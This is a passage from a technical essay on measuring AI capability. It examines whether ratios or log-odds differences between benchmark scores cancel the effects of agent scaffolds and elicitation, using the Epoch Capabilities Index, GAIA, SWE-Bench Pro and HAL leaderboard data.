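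Real agents can also notice and recover from errors, in which case losses don't compound as simply. A better model may need fewer steps, which would make n depend on θ.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the best-known attempt to put many benchmarks on one scale, uses almost the same equations. It models a score as a logistic function of α(C − D), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The paper fits this function to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The continuously updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks (Epoch AI, *Included benchmarks*).

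The formula has no term for elicitation. If a scaffold lowers one model's effective capability by the same amount on every benchmark, the fit gives that model a lower C. If a benchmark's usual scaffold reduces every model's effective capability by the same amount, the fit gives that benchmark a higher D, which does not distort comparisons between models. Only an interaction between model and benchmark, such as a scaffold that lowers one model's score on one benchmark, would appear as a poor fit.

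Ho and colleagues faced a version of the shift problem in their fit. Adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does stretching the scale while shrinking the slopes. They removed the ambiguity by setting the difficulty of one old benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. The current index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These choices fix the zero and the unit of the scale, but they don't show how much capability poor elicitation has hidden. Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that modelling assumptions also determine the size of the intervals, as they do for IQ. The same objection would apply to a θ recovered from a score ratio, because that θ is also a position on a curve that somebody chose.

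#### A pair with unequal slopes

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. The slope is 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. A model at 140 on the index should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. The ratio of the ARC-AGI score to the WeirdML score is 0.64 for the weaker model and 1.22 for the stronger one, so it is sensitive to capability between these two points.

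The ratio stops changing with capability near 155, where the two sensitivities happen to be equal, and falls after that. Epoch AI's formula gives a ratio of 1.25 for models at both 151 and 160. If the stronger model's scaffold loses a fifth of its successes on both benchmarks, the two models have the same scores, about 61% and 76%. So even when elicitation changes both scores by exactly the same factor and neither benchmark is near its floor, a ratio can be consistent with two capabilities nine points apart.

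Mismatch matters here too. If elicitation falls 10% short on ARC-AGI alone, a model at 150 appears to score about 147. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that when the index was launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

In the shift form, unequal slopes don't cancel the scaffold's effect. A model at 150 whose scaffold lowers its effective capability by ten points scores 39% and 25%, the same as a well-elicited model at 140. Unequal slopes would help if the scaffold lowered the log-odds of success by the same amount on both benchmarks, because the difference in log-odds would then be 0.13 × (C − 145.4), which doesn't depend on the scaffold. But the scaffold would then have to lower effective capability by 2.6 times as many index points on WeirdML as on ARC-AGI, and there is no obvious reason why it should.

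#### Taking the highest score

Epoch AI deals with elicitation mostly before the fit. When a model has several scores on one benchmark, from different reasoning-effort settings or different companies' servers, Epoch AI takes the highest to capture the upper end of the model's capabilities. METR (2024) similarly advised testers with several versions of a model or scaffold to use the one that performs best.

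Taking the higher score on each benchmark is sensible when each score is used on its own, because it reduces the shortfall, but it can make a ratio less accurate. Suppose again that θ = 1 in the model, and that one setting loses 10% of successes on both benchmarks, while another loses nothing on the easier benchmark and 30% on the harder one. The ratio within the first setting gives θ = 1 exactly. Taking the higher scores combines an easier score that has no loss with a harder score that is 10% too low. The estimate then falls to 0.77, even though both scores are at least as accurate as before, because they are no longer reduced by the same factor.

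The index's data would be hard to use for ratios anyway. Ho and colleagues say that the external scores they use generally come from different scaffolds for different models, even on the same benchmark. They left out the many agents built specially for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs to fix, partly because tuning a model for one benchmark would make its estimated capability unrepresentative. Epoch AI's own tests are more consistent, but they also change. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a major upgrade to its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026 significantly improved scores for the same models.

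The index does use the multiplier form in one place, to correct for faulty questions. Even a perfect model can't reach 100% on a benchmark with faulty questions, so Epoch AI rescales the scores to make the highest possible score count as 1. The first version of FrontierMath had an error rate of 43% in its three easier tiers and 40% in its hardest tier. Those rates cap the scores at 57% and 60%, so dividing the uncorrected hardest-tier score by the uncorrected score on the easier tiers would give a ratio about 5% too high. This correction is easy because somebody counted the faulty questions, but nobody can count the successes that a scaffold has lost.

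The ratio also works only if both benchmarks measure the same capability. In the worked example, a model with a capability of 1 on the easier benchmark's subject and 0.86 on the harder one's would get the same scores as a model with a 10% shortfall in elicitation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test of working out where a photograph was taken, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. They read this as weak evidence that the companies optimize for different things. A ratio of the two scores would reflect that specialization, and a tester could easily mistake it for a difference in elicitation or general capability.

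### Which form fits real scores

Finding out which of the three forms is right requires testing the same models with weak and strong elicitation on several benchmarks. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this. It forecasts the best scores that agents would reach, separately for low and high elicitation. Low elicitation meant a simple, unoptimized scaffold without extra computing at test time, and high elicitation meant the best publicly reported scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 62.2% with high.

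Their main method first extended a straight line through models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, to predict the best model's rating on a future date. It then used an S-shaped curve to convert that rating into a benchmark score. For January 2026, it predicted 54% on SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 87% with high. For Cybench, a set of tasks from hacking competitions, it predicted 55% and 66%.

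If low elicitation multiplied every score by a common factor, the low forecast divided by the high one would be the same on both benchmarks, but it is 0.62 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.83 on Cybench. The ratio between benchmarks also changes, with SWE-bench Verified divided by Cybench rising from 0.98 with low elicitation to 1.32 with high. Elicitation doesn't shift log-odds by a common amount either, since the gap between low and high is 1.74 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.46 on Cybench.

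Unequal slopes could explain the log-odds result, but the forecast dates allow a cleaner test of the shift form. The forecast rating rises linearly over time, so a fixed loss of capability should cause the same delay on every benchmark. Pimpale and colleagues expected high-elicitation agents to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026 and low-elicitation agents in January 2028, 22 months later. On Cybench the dates were December 2026 and June 2027, six months apart. These dates are very uncertain (the 95% interval for high elicitation on Cybench runs from April 2026 to April 2029), but the central forecasts don't fit the same shift on both benchmarks.

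Compounding would fit if SWE-bench Verified tasks took about 2.6 times as many steps as Cybench tasks. With only two benchmarks, some ratio of step counts will always fit, so the fit is not evidence for compounding unless someone counts the steps.

This may not be a fair test of the shared-factor idea. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that the gap on Cybench is narrow because few people had tried to optimize agents for it. If so, "high elicitation" would mean a lot of tuning on one benchmark and very little on the other, and the mismatch would reflect unequal effort rather than how a single scaffold behaves across the two.

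Fixed scaffolds give a more direct comparison, but only on one benchmark at a time. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* tested three versions of GPT-5.4 on a set of coding tasks in Terminus-2, which offers only a command line, and OpenAI's Codex scaffold.

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Terminus-2 divided by Codex | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 0.92 | 0.17 |
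| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The last two columns both vary across models. The plain scaffold lowered the largest model's score only slightly but lowered the smaller models' scores a lot, so a factor measured on one model would be wrong for others in the same family. A single model could still have the same factor on different benchmarks, but that factor would depend on the model as well as the scaffold.

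Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) groups tasks by length, which allows a rough check on compounding. GPT-5.5 solved 92% of the tasks under 15 minutes in a minimal scaffold and 86% in Codex. Tasks of one to four hours are at least four times as long. If the number of steps grows in proportion to time and losses compound, GPT-5.5 should have solved at least 24% fewer of these long tasks in Codex than in the minimal scaffold. It solved 50% of them in both. This is only weak evidence against compounding, because there are just 42 such tasks and the predicted loss is about five of them. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2% of its short-task successes and 4% of its long-task successes when it moved from the minimal scaffold to Claude Code, which is consistent with almost any hypothesis about compounding.

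### How the forecasts turned out

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best scores at the end of 2025, close to the date of the January 2026 forecasts. It also covers RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning research problems on which a score of 1 matches a human expert baseline. Pimpale and colleagues made only a low-elicitation forecast for RE-Bench.

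| Benchmark | Low-elicitation forecast | High-elicitation forecast | Best score, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.13 |

The high-elicitation forecast was six points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. Poor elicitation of the Cybench scores used for the forecast would produce roughly this pattern, but it could also be that the models improved faster at hacking. The RE-Bench result is well above the forecast, but it comes from five of the seven problems and may not reflect low elicitation.

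The low-elicitation forecast for SWE-bench Verified was much less accurate. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) reports a run in which the benchmark's own team gave every model the same simple scaffold and instructions. The best model scored 76.8%, while the forecast was 54%. By September 2026, ten models had passed 90% in the minimal scaffold that Vals AI uses, and the best had reached 97%. Pimpale and colleagues had expected low-elicitation agents to reach 90% in January 2028.

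Part of the miss comes from what counts as low elicitation. Many of the models in the February run used high reasoning effort, and Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts left out such gains from extra computing and might be too conservative. Contamination may also have raised the later scores, and Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "flawed". But the gap between simple and elaborate set-ups had nearly closed. The score in the simple scaffold was 76.8%, and the best reported score was 80.9%.

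This is a problem for anyone who wants to measure an elicitation factor once and reuse it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's two scores imply that a simple scaffold multiplies the result by 0.53. Dividing the 76.8% score by that factor gives 145%, which is impossible. Treating the same gap as a shift in log-odds gives 92%, which is possible but 11 points above the best score anyone had reported by the end of 2025.

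## GAIA: two difficulty levels under three scaffolds

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested the same models in the same scaffolds on tasks at two difficulty levels. It aimed to measure how much the choice of scaffold changes a score, but it reports the scores for each level separately, so readers can divide one level's score by the other's and see whether the scaffold's effect cancels.

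GAIA is a benchmark of questions for a general assistant, with short answers that a program can check. One Level 2 question asks for the last word before the second chorus of a certain Michael Jackson single, so the agent has to work out which song is meant and find the lyrics. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes Level 1 questions as taking at most five steps and one tool, and Level 2 questions as taking five to ten steps and several tools.

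Starace tested three Anthropic models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, from least to most capable), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each model tried 53 Level 1 questions and 86 Level 2 questions three times in each of the three scaffolds, for a total of 6,255 attempts. To save money, he left extended reasoning off for every model, so the scores are probably below what the models could reach.

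The scaffolds organize the work differently:

- **ReAct** is a single loop in which the model alternates between thinking and using tools.
- **Planner-Actor-Rater (PAR)** has the same model play three roles. It writes a plan, carries the plan out with tools, then judges the answer and can send it back for more work.
- **Planner-Executor** has the model write a plan without any tools, and a fresh prompt then carries it out. Nobody checks the answer.

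PAR and Planner-Executor have the same tools: web search, a command line, Python and a text editor. ReAct has a web browser instead of the search tool, and no text editor. Starace had planned to give all three the same tools but ran ReAct in its default form. Any comparison with ReAct therefore mixes the effects of the tools and the loop, and he treats only the comparison between PAR and Planner-Executor as clean.

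### A fault that hit one level harder

During the tests, Anthropic's service began returning an error code that its own software library couldn't read. This ended 314 attempts, all by Claude models in PAR or Planner-Executor. Starace reports the scores with these attempts counted as failures (the full data) and with them excluded.

The fault is an example of a mismatch. In the six affected combinations of model and scaffold, it ended 7.5% of the Level 1 attempts and 15.6% of the Level 2 attempts. The greater length of Level 2 tasks explains only part of this difference. The agents made about 1.4 times as many tool calls at Level 2, so if every call carried the same risk, the fault would have ended about 11% of the attempts there. For Opus in PAR, counting the faulty attempts as failures multiplies the Level 1 score by 0.94 and the Level 2 score by 0.83. Because these factors differ, they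 don't cancel in the ratio of the Level 2 score to the Level 1 score, which falls from 1.04 to 0.92.

Leaving out the faulty attempts seems the better choice, since a crash has little to do with the model's ability. But the fault tended to occur after the software had trimmed old web links from a long conversation, so the excluded attempts probably include a disproportionate share of hard questions. The scores without them may therefore be somewhat too high, especially at Level 2.

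### The fifteen ratios

Only the last column of the table includes the faulty attempts. Each ratio is the Level 2 score divided by the Level 1 score, and the log-odds column gives the Level 2 log-odds minus the Level 1 log-odds.

| Model | Scaffold | Level 1 | Level 2 | Ratio | Log-odds difference | Ratio, full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | ReAct | 45.9% | 31.4% | 0.68 | −0.62 | 0.68 |
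| Haiku | PAR | 48.3% | 50.7% | 1.05 | 0.09 | 0.93 |
| Haiku | Planner-Executor | 23.4% | 24.5% | 1.05 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| Sonnet | ReAct | 66.0% | 52.3% | 0.79 | −0.57 | 0.79 |
| Sonnet | PAR | 78.9% | 74.4% | 0.94 | −0.25 | 0.85 |
| Sonnet | Planner-Executor | 79.5% | 71.0% | 0.89 | −0.46 | 0.82 |
| Opus | ReAct | 83.0% | 55.8% | 0.67 | −1.35 | 0.67 |
| Opus | PAR | 80.7% | 83.7% | 1.04 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
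| Opus | Planner-Executor | 83.6% | 82.4% | 0.99 | −0.08 | 0.93 |
| Gemini | ReAct | 78.6% | 69.4% | 0.88 | −0.48 | 0.88 |
| Gemini | PAR | 83.0% | 75.2% | 0.91 | −0.48 | 0.91 |
| Gemini | Planner-Executor | 84.3% | 86.0% | 1.02 | 0.14 | 1.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | ReAct | 81.1% | 76.4% | 0.94 | −0.29 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.5 | PAR | 84.3% | 77.9% | 0.92 | −0.42 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.5 | Planner-Executor | 84.9% | 82.2% | 0.97 | −0.20 | 0.97 |

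The ratio cancels the effect of the scaffold best for Haiku. Moving Haiku from PAR to Planner-Executor roughly halves both scores, but the ratio stays at 1.05. A tester who had only the Planner-Executor scores would therefore get the same ratio as one who used PAR, the much better scaffold.

But this case can't show whether the loss takes the multiplier form or the shift form, because Haiku's two scores are nearly equal in PAR and would stay so under either. The log-odds difference also hardly changes, from 0.09 to 0.06. Telling the two forms apart would require a model with very different scores on the two levels and a scaffold change that changes both scores.

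The effect of the scaffold cancels least for Opus. Moving it from ReAct to PAR raises its Level 2 score by half and slightly lowers its Level 1 score, so the ratio of Level 2 to Level 1 rises from 0.67 to 1.04. On the log-odds scale, the difference between Level 2 and Level 1 goes from −1.35 to 0.21. The ratio therefore depends on the scaffold and can't be treated as a property of the model alone.

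With the full data, Haiku's ratio is a little less stable (0.93 in PAR and 0.99 in Planner-Executor), and Opus's ratio goes from 0.67 to 0.92. The missing attempts can't explain the change in Opus's ratio. Even if, without the faults, every faulty Level 2 attempt in PAR would have failed and every faulty Level 1 attempt would have succeeded, the ratio in PAR would still be 0.85.

Starace fitted a regression to the log-odds of success and found strong evidence that the effect of the scaffold differs between models. The regression has a term for difficulty level, but it assumes that a scaffold changes a given model's log-odds by the same amount on both levels, so it can't test whether the effect differs between levels. For Opus, it estimates that PAR adds 1.20 to the log-odds. The change in log-odds calculated from the raw scores is −0.16 at Level 1 and 1.40 at Level 2.

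### The ratio identifies the scaffold, not the model

In PAR, Haiku and Opus have nearly the same ratio (1.05 and 1.04), but their Level 2 scores are 50.7% and 83.7%. Even if the ratio had cancelled the scaffold's effect perfectly for both models, it would not have shown that Opus is far more capable.

The same two models also have nearly equal ratios in ReAct, at 0.68 and 0.67. So for Haiku and Opus, the ratio differs between ReAct and the other scaffolds but barely differs between the models, which is the opposite of what the method is meant to achieve.

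Scores on the two levels respond to capability in almost the same way. Level 2 questions take more steps, but under PAR and Planner-Executor they are hardly more difficult for these models. If two benchmarks are equally difficult and their curves have the same shape, the ratio is 1 for every model. The Planner-Executor results are close to this. Level 2 scores range from 24.5% to 86.0%, but the ratios range only from 0.89 to 1.05, and the weakest model has the highest ratio.

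A pair of levels further apart in difficulty might do better. Starace left out Level 3, the hardest. Mustahsan and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored only 6.6% on it and GPT-5 scored 44.2%. But Level 3 has just 26 questions. If we treat these as a sample of possible Level 3 questions, GPT-4o's score is uncertain by about 40% of its value, even though Mustahsan and colleagues ran every question 64 times. A ratio that uses that score would be at least as uncertain.

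### Which changes are larger than chance

Some of the ratios in the table would differ even if the scaffold made no difference, because each score comes from a limited number of questions. Efird (2025), in *An Epidemiologic Approach for Estimating Risk Reduction and Asymptotic Power*, gives the standard approximation from medical statistics, where researchers often divide one group's risk by another's. For a successes in n₁ attempts and b successes in n₂ attempts, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is about

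√(1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/b − 1/n₂)

Opus in PAR succeeded on 180 of 215 attempts at Level 2 and 121 of 150 at Level 1. The formula gives 0.050, so the ratio is uncertain by about 5%.

This is too optimistic, because three attempts at one question aren't three independent pieces of evidence. A model that solves a question once will probably solve it again. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against pooling repeated answers for this reason. The size of the correction depends on the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between questions rather than from luck between attempts. With K attempts per question, Miller's formulas imply that the true variance is larger than the pooled one by a factor of

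1 + (K − 1)ρ

Mustahsan and colleagues measured ρ on these two levels as 0.56 to 0.66 for GPT-4o and 0.75 to 0.77 for GPT-5. For three attempts, these values make the variance 2.1 to 2.5 times as large and raise the standard error for Opus from 0.050 to between 0.073 and 0.080. Starace computed his published intervals by resampling whole questions, which accounts for the correlation directly, and they imply a standard error of 0.075.

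Another correction works in the opposite direction. Opus faced the same questions in ReAct and in PAR, so an unusually easy set would have raised both scores, and comparing the scaffolds cancels part of that effect. Miller's formula for this case subtracts twice the covariance of the two scores. Starace gives intervals for each score and for the difference between each pair of scaffolds, which together determine the covariance. For the change in Opus's ratio from ReAct to PAR, the correction lowers the standard error from 0.119 to 0.075. The correction doesn't apply to a single ratio, because Level 1 and Level 2 have different questions.

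The next table shows all 15 changes of scaffold with both corrections applied. Each cell gives the factor by which the ratio changed and, in brackets, the size of that change on the log scale, in standard errors. A bracketed value above 1.96 would be significant at the 5% level if only one change were being tested.

| Model | ReAct to PAR | ReAct to Planner-Executor | PAR to Planner-Executor |
|---|---|---|---|
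| Haiku | 1.53 (2.4) | 1.53 (1.6) | 1.00 (0.0) |
| Sonnet | 1.19 (1.4) | 1.13 (1.1) | 0.95 (0.8) |
| Opus | 1.54 (5.8) | 1.47 (4.9) | 0.95 (1.2) |
| Gemini | 1.03 (0.3) | 1.16 (1.9) | 1.13 (1.6) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.98 (0.3) | 1.03 (0.5) | 1.05 (1.0) |

Three changes exceed 1.96 standard errors, but with 15 tests we should expect 0.75 false alarms even if no ratio really changed. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares six language models on shared questions, which also makes 15 pairs. Five differences looked significant, but only three survived a correction for the number of tests. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% significance threshold by 15, so a change here must exceed about 2.9 standard errors. Only the two changes from ReAct for Opus pass. They also pass on the log-odds scale (4.7 and 3.4) and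 with the full data (3.7 and 3.3). Haiku's change from ReAct to PAR doesn't pass on either scale, and with the full data it falls to 1.7.

These errors include the noise from treating the 139 questions as a sample of all the questions GAIA could have included. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that someone who cares only about a fixed set of questions can ignore this noise and count only the random variation between attempts. The larger error, which includes both, is the right one for a claim about how scaffolds affect easy and hard tasks in general.

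The ratio clearly failed for one model, in comparisons where the tools changed as well as the scaffold. Between PAR and Planner-Executor, where the tools stayed the same, no ratio changed by more than chance would explain. This is weak evidence for the method, because most scores hardly moved between those two scaffolds and there was little for a ratio to cancel. Only Haiku's scores moved a lot at both levels. Its ratio was 1.05 under both scaffolds, but that exact match is partly luck, since the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 35% to a rise of 54%. With three attempts per question, Starace would have needed roughly 2,900 questions to narrow that interval to about 10% either way.

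### Why Opus's ratio changed

The most likely cause is the difference in tools. Level 1 questions need at most one tool and Level 2 several, so replacing a search tool with a browser could easily do more harm at Level 2. Opus's results fit this explanation well, since its Level 1 score in ReAct is as good as in the other scaffolds.

The tools can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.5 did nearly as well at Level 2 in ReAct (76.4%) as in PAR (77.9%). Any drop caused by the browser was much larger for Opus. Most of Gemini's improvement at Level 2 came between PAR (75.2%) and Planner-Executor (86.0%), which have nominally the same tools. However, the search tool uses each company's own search service where there is one, so Claude and Gemini may have used different search engines.

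Another possibility, which Starace raises himself, is that a ceiling at Level 1 left the better models too little room to improve. Opus's Level 2 score rose by a factor of 1.5 from ReAct to PAR. The multiplier form would require its Level 1 score to rise by the same factor, from 83% to 125%, which is impossible. The shift form would put it at 95%. The actual score was 81%, and Starace's interval for the Level 1 difference, from a fall of 9.5 points to a rise of 4.8, excludes a rise to 95%.

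The shift form could still be right if the real maximum at Level 1 is well below 100%, since some questions may have wrong reference answers or depend on web pages that have changed. None of the 15 combinations scored above 85% at Level 1, and four different models came within about six points of that in at least one scaffold. With such a maximum, Opus would have been near it in all three scaffolds, and its ratio would be roughly its Level 2 score divided by a constant. A ceiling can't explain Haiku's results, because its Level 1 score was far below any such maximum but rose only from 46% to 48%, while its Level 2 score rose from 31% to 51%. However, Haiku's change may be due to chance.

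Contamination would produce a similar pattern. The questions and answers that Starace used are public, and a model that remembers an answer doesn't need a good scaffold to give it. He argues that memory can't be the main source of the Level 1 scores, because the gap between the best and worst scaffold is similar at both levels for most models. That is roughly true of the full data, but without the faulty attempts, the gap for Opus is 3 points at Level 1 and 28 points at Level 2, as one would expect if it had memorized many of the easier answers. A ceiling or a missing tool would also produce this difference, and the scores aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

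### Coding tasks in three scaffolds

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) provide a check using a different kind of task. Their benchmark has 642 software problems from real projects, and they class 51 of them as hard. They ran three models with downloadable weights (GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling) in three scaffolds. One, mini-swe-agent, offers only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add tools for reading, searching and editing files and have no such time limit.

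The 642 tasks include the hard ones, so dividing the hard score by the overall score would count successes on hard tasks in both the numerator and the denominator. The table instead compares the hard tasks with the other 591, whose results come from subtracting the hard-task counts from the overall counts.

| Model | Scaffold | Hard tasks | Other tasks | Ratio | Log-odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
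| GLM-5.3 | mini-swe-agent | 84.3% | 96.6% | 0.87 | −1.67 |
| GLM-5.3 | Pi | 86.3% | 97.5% | 0.89 | −1.81 |
| GLM-5.3 | OpenCode | 86.3% | 97.3% | 0.89 | −1.74 |
| Kimi K3 | mini-swe-agent | 88.2% | 98.3% | 0.90 | −2.05 |
| Kimi K3 | Pi | 80.4% | 97.3% | 0.83 | −2.17 |
| Kimi K3 | OpenCode | 88.2% | 98.5% | 0.90 | −2.15 |
| Inkling | mini-swe-agent | 56.9% | 92.7% | 0.61 | −2.27 |
| Inkling | Pi | 41.2% | 87.8% | 0.47 | −2.33 |
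| Inkling | OpenCode | 62.7% | 94.1% | 0.67 | −2.24 |

The scaffold barely changes the scores of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, so their stable ratios are little evidence that ratios cancel the effect of elicitation. Kimi K3's lower ratio in Pi comes from four hard tasks. Five of its failures in Pi happened because Pi and the grading program used different versions of a piece of software. If a few of these failures were on hard tasks, they would be enough to explain the drop.

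Inkling is the informative case because it did clearly worse in Pi than in OpenCode. It solved 34% fewer hard tasks (21, down from 32) but 7% fewer of the others, so the ratio of its hard-task score to its score on the others fell from 0.67 to 0.47. If Pi had reduced its successes by 7% on both groups, it would have solved 30 hard tasks. If Pi had instead lowered its log-odds of success by the same amount on both, it would have solved 22, close to the actual 21.

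The shift form fits Inkling well, and the ratio fails in the way that form predicts. The evidence is limited because there are few hard tasks and only one attempt counts for each. The fall in the ratio is about 1.8 standard errors by Efird's formula. The true standard error is probably smaller, since Inkling faced the same tasks in both scaffolds, but Dan and colleagues don't publish the paired results for the hard tasks alone. They also chose the hard tasks partly because models had failed them. Some of those failures will have been bad luck, which makes the hard tasks look harder than they are and may distort the comparison.

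At least for Inkling, the log-odds difference cancels the effect of the scaffold, as the ratio was supposed to do. It stays between −2.24 and −2.33 while the scaffold changes the hard score by more than 20 points. But it is almost as constant across models. In OpenCode, Kimi K3 solved 45 hard tasks and Inkling solved 32, yet their log-odds differences are −2.15 and −2.24. That gap is much smaller than the standard error of Inkling's figure alone, which is about 0.3.

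## Nine agent benchmarks: how much of the scaffold effect is shared

The GAIA and coding results each come from a single benchmark, split into easier and harder tasks. To compare scores on two separate benchmarks, a tester needs to know how much of a scaffold's effect carries over from one to the other. Measuring this requires data on many scaffolds and several benchmarks.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analyses 29,923 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a platform on which a Princeton University research group tests AI agents. The runs cover 54 models, 13 scaffolds and nine benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks involve scientific programming (CORE-Bench Hard, SciCode and ScienceAgentBench), and the others include web browsing, airline customer service and programming contests. In each run, one model in one scaffold tries one task and either succeeds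 or fails.

Hardy and colleagues count the same model at two levels of reasoning effort as two different models. Effort is normally part of elicitation, so they attribute some of the effect of elicitation to the models.

### Ten sources of variation

They write the log-odds of success in a run as a sum:

log-odds = μ + B + I + M + A + BM + BA + MA + IM + IA + BMA

Here μ is the overall average, and every other term is an adjustment that averages zero. B depends on the benchmark, I on the individual task (or item), M on the model and A on the scaffold (or agent). A term with two or three letters is an interaction. For example, BA is how much better or worse a scaffold does on one benchmark than expected from its general quality.

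The table gives the estimated standard deviation of each term's adjustment in log-odds, with a 95% interval. The last column gives the squares of these standard deviations. These are the variance components, the part of the variance in log-odds that comes from each source.

| Term | What it captures | Standard deviation | 95% interval | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | A model's general capability | 0.78 | 0.52 to 1.07 | 0.61 |
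| BM | A model's extra strength or weakness on one benchmark | 0.52 | 0.12 to 0.80 | 0.27 |
| A | A scaffold's effect on all models and benchmarks | 0.79 | 0.06 to 1.74 | 0.62 |
| MA | How well a scaffold suits one model, on all benchmarks | 0.36 | 0.05 to 0.61 | 0.13 |
| BA | How well a scaffold suits one benchmark, for all models | 0.69 | 0.06 to 1.43 | 0.48 |
| BMA | How well a scaffold suits one model on one benchmark | 0.55 | 0.24 to 0.79 | 0.30 |
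| B | Difficulty of the benchmark | 2.45 | 1.39 to 4.21 | 6.00 |
| I | Difficulty of the task within its benchmark | 2.41 | 2.25 to 2.58 | 5.81 |
| IA | How well a scaffold suits one task | 1.03 | 0.93 to 1.14 | 1.06 |
| IM | How well a model suits one task | 0.88 | 0.75 to 1.01 | 0.77 |

If a model solves a task half the time in an average scaffold, a scaffold one standard deviation better raises its chance of success to 69%. Switching to a model one standard deviation more capable has almost the same effect. Hardy and colleagues estimate a probability of about 50% that models vary more than scaffolds.

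They think there is an 84% probability that the scaffold matters more than the model on individual tasks. A scaffold can therefore change which tasks an agent solves without changing its overall score much.

### Subtracting one benchmark from another

Suppose one model takes two benchmarks in the same scaffold, and each benchmark has so many tasks that the task effects average out. Subtracting the log-odds on benchmark 2 from the log-odds on benchmark 1 leaves

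(B₁ − B₂) + (BM₁ − BM₂) + (BA₁ − BA₂) + (BMA₁ − BMA₂)

The terms A and MA cancel because they are the same on both benchmarks, which is what a tester would hope for. But M, the model's general capability, also cancels, as it does in the shift form.

B₁ − B₂ is the same for every model and scaffold, so a tester can estimate it from other models' results and remove it. The remaining terms mix the model's specific strengths (BM) with the scaffold's specific effects (BA and BMA).

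How well the subtraction works depends on how much of the scaffold's effect the two benchmarks share. For a fixed model, the shared scaffold variance is A plus MA, or about 0.75, and the unshared variance is BA plus BMA, or about 0.78. A single score contains both, so its scaffold variance is about 1.53. Subtracting one score from the other cancels the shared effects, but the unshared effects are independent, so their variances add. The scaffold variance of the difference is twice 0.78, or about 1.56.

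So the subtraction does not reduce the scaffold variance. It removes 0.75 and adds 0.78. It would reduce the total only if more than half of the scaffold variance were shared, and the estimate is 49%.

Benchmark-specific capability contributes 0.54 to the variance of the difference, or about 26% of what remains after removing B₁ − B₂. In a single score, general and benchmark-specific capability together make up about 36%. If each model ran in a scaffold chosen at random, a single score would therefore be a better measure of capability than the difference.

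These figures don't account for chance in which tasks each benchmark includes. With 50 tasks per benchmark, task-level interactions and random variation lower the 26% to about 23%.

M drops out partly because Hardy and colleagues' sum gives general capability the same weight on every benchmark. If benchmarks had different slopes, as in the Epoch Capabilities Index, some general capability would remain after the subtraction. In Hardy and colleagues' analysis, any such remainder would tend to appear in BM. The 26% may therefore include a little general capability, but it can't include much more of it than BM does.

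### How uncertain the split is

The even split between shared and unshared scaffold effects is a rough estimate. The interval for A alone runs from near zero to more than twice the central value. If the other terms stayed at their central values, the difference would have 71% more scaffold variance than a single score with A at the bottom of its interval, and 60% less with A at the top.

The intervals are wide because 11 of the 13 scaffolds ran on only one benchmark. If a scaffold does well on its only benchmark, we can't tell from the data whether it is good in general or just suits that benchmark. Only HAL Generalist, which ran on eight benchmarks, and browser-use, which ran on two, provide direct evidence on this question. The evidence for MA is also limited, since at least 131 of the 209 model-scaffold pairs ran on only one benchmark.

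To check how sensitive their results were, Hardy and colleagues removed one benchmark–scaffold combination at a time and refitted with a faster method. A ranged from 0.8% to 3.7% of the total variance, and BA from zero to 3.5%. They are not very worried by this, because A and BA both cancel when two models run in the same scaffold on the same benchmark. But if you compare one model's scores on two benchmarks, the split between A and BA determines whether subtraction cancels the scaffold effect.

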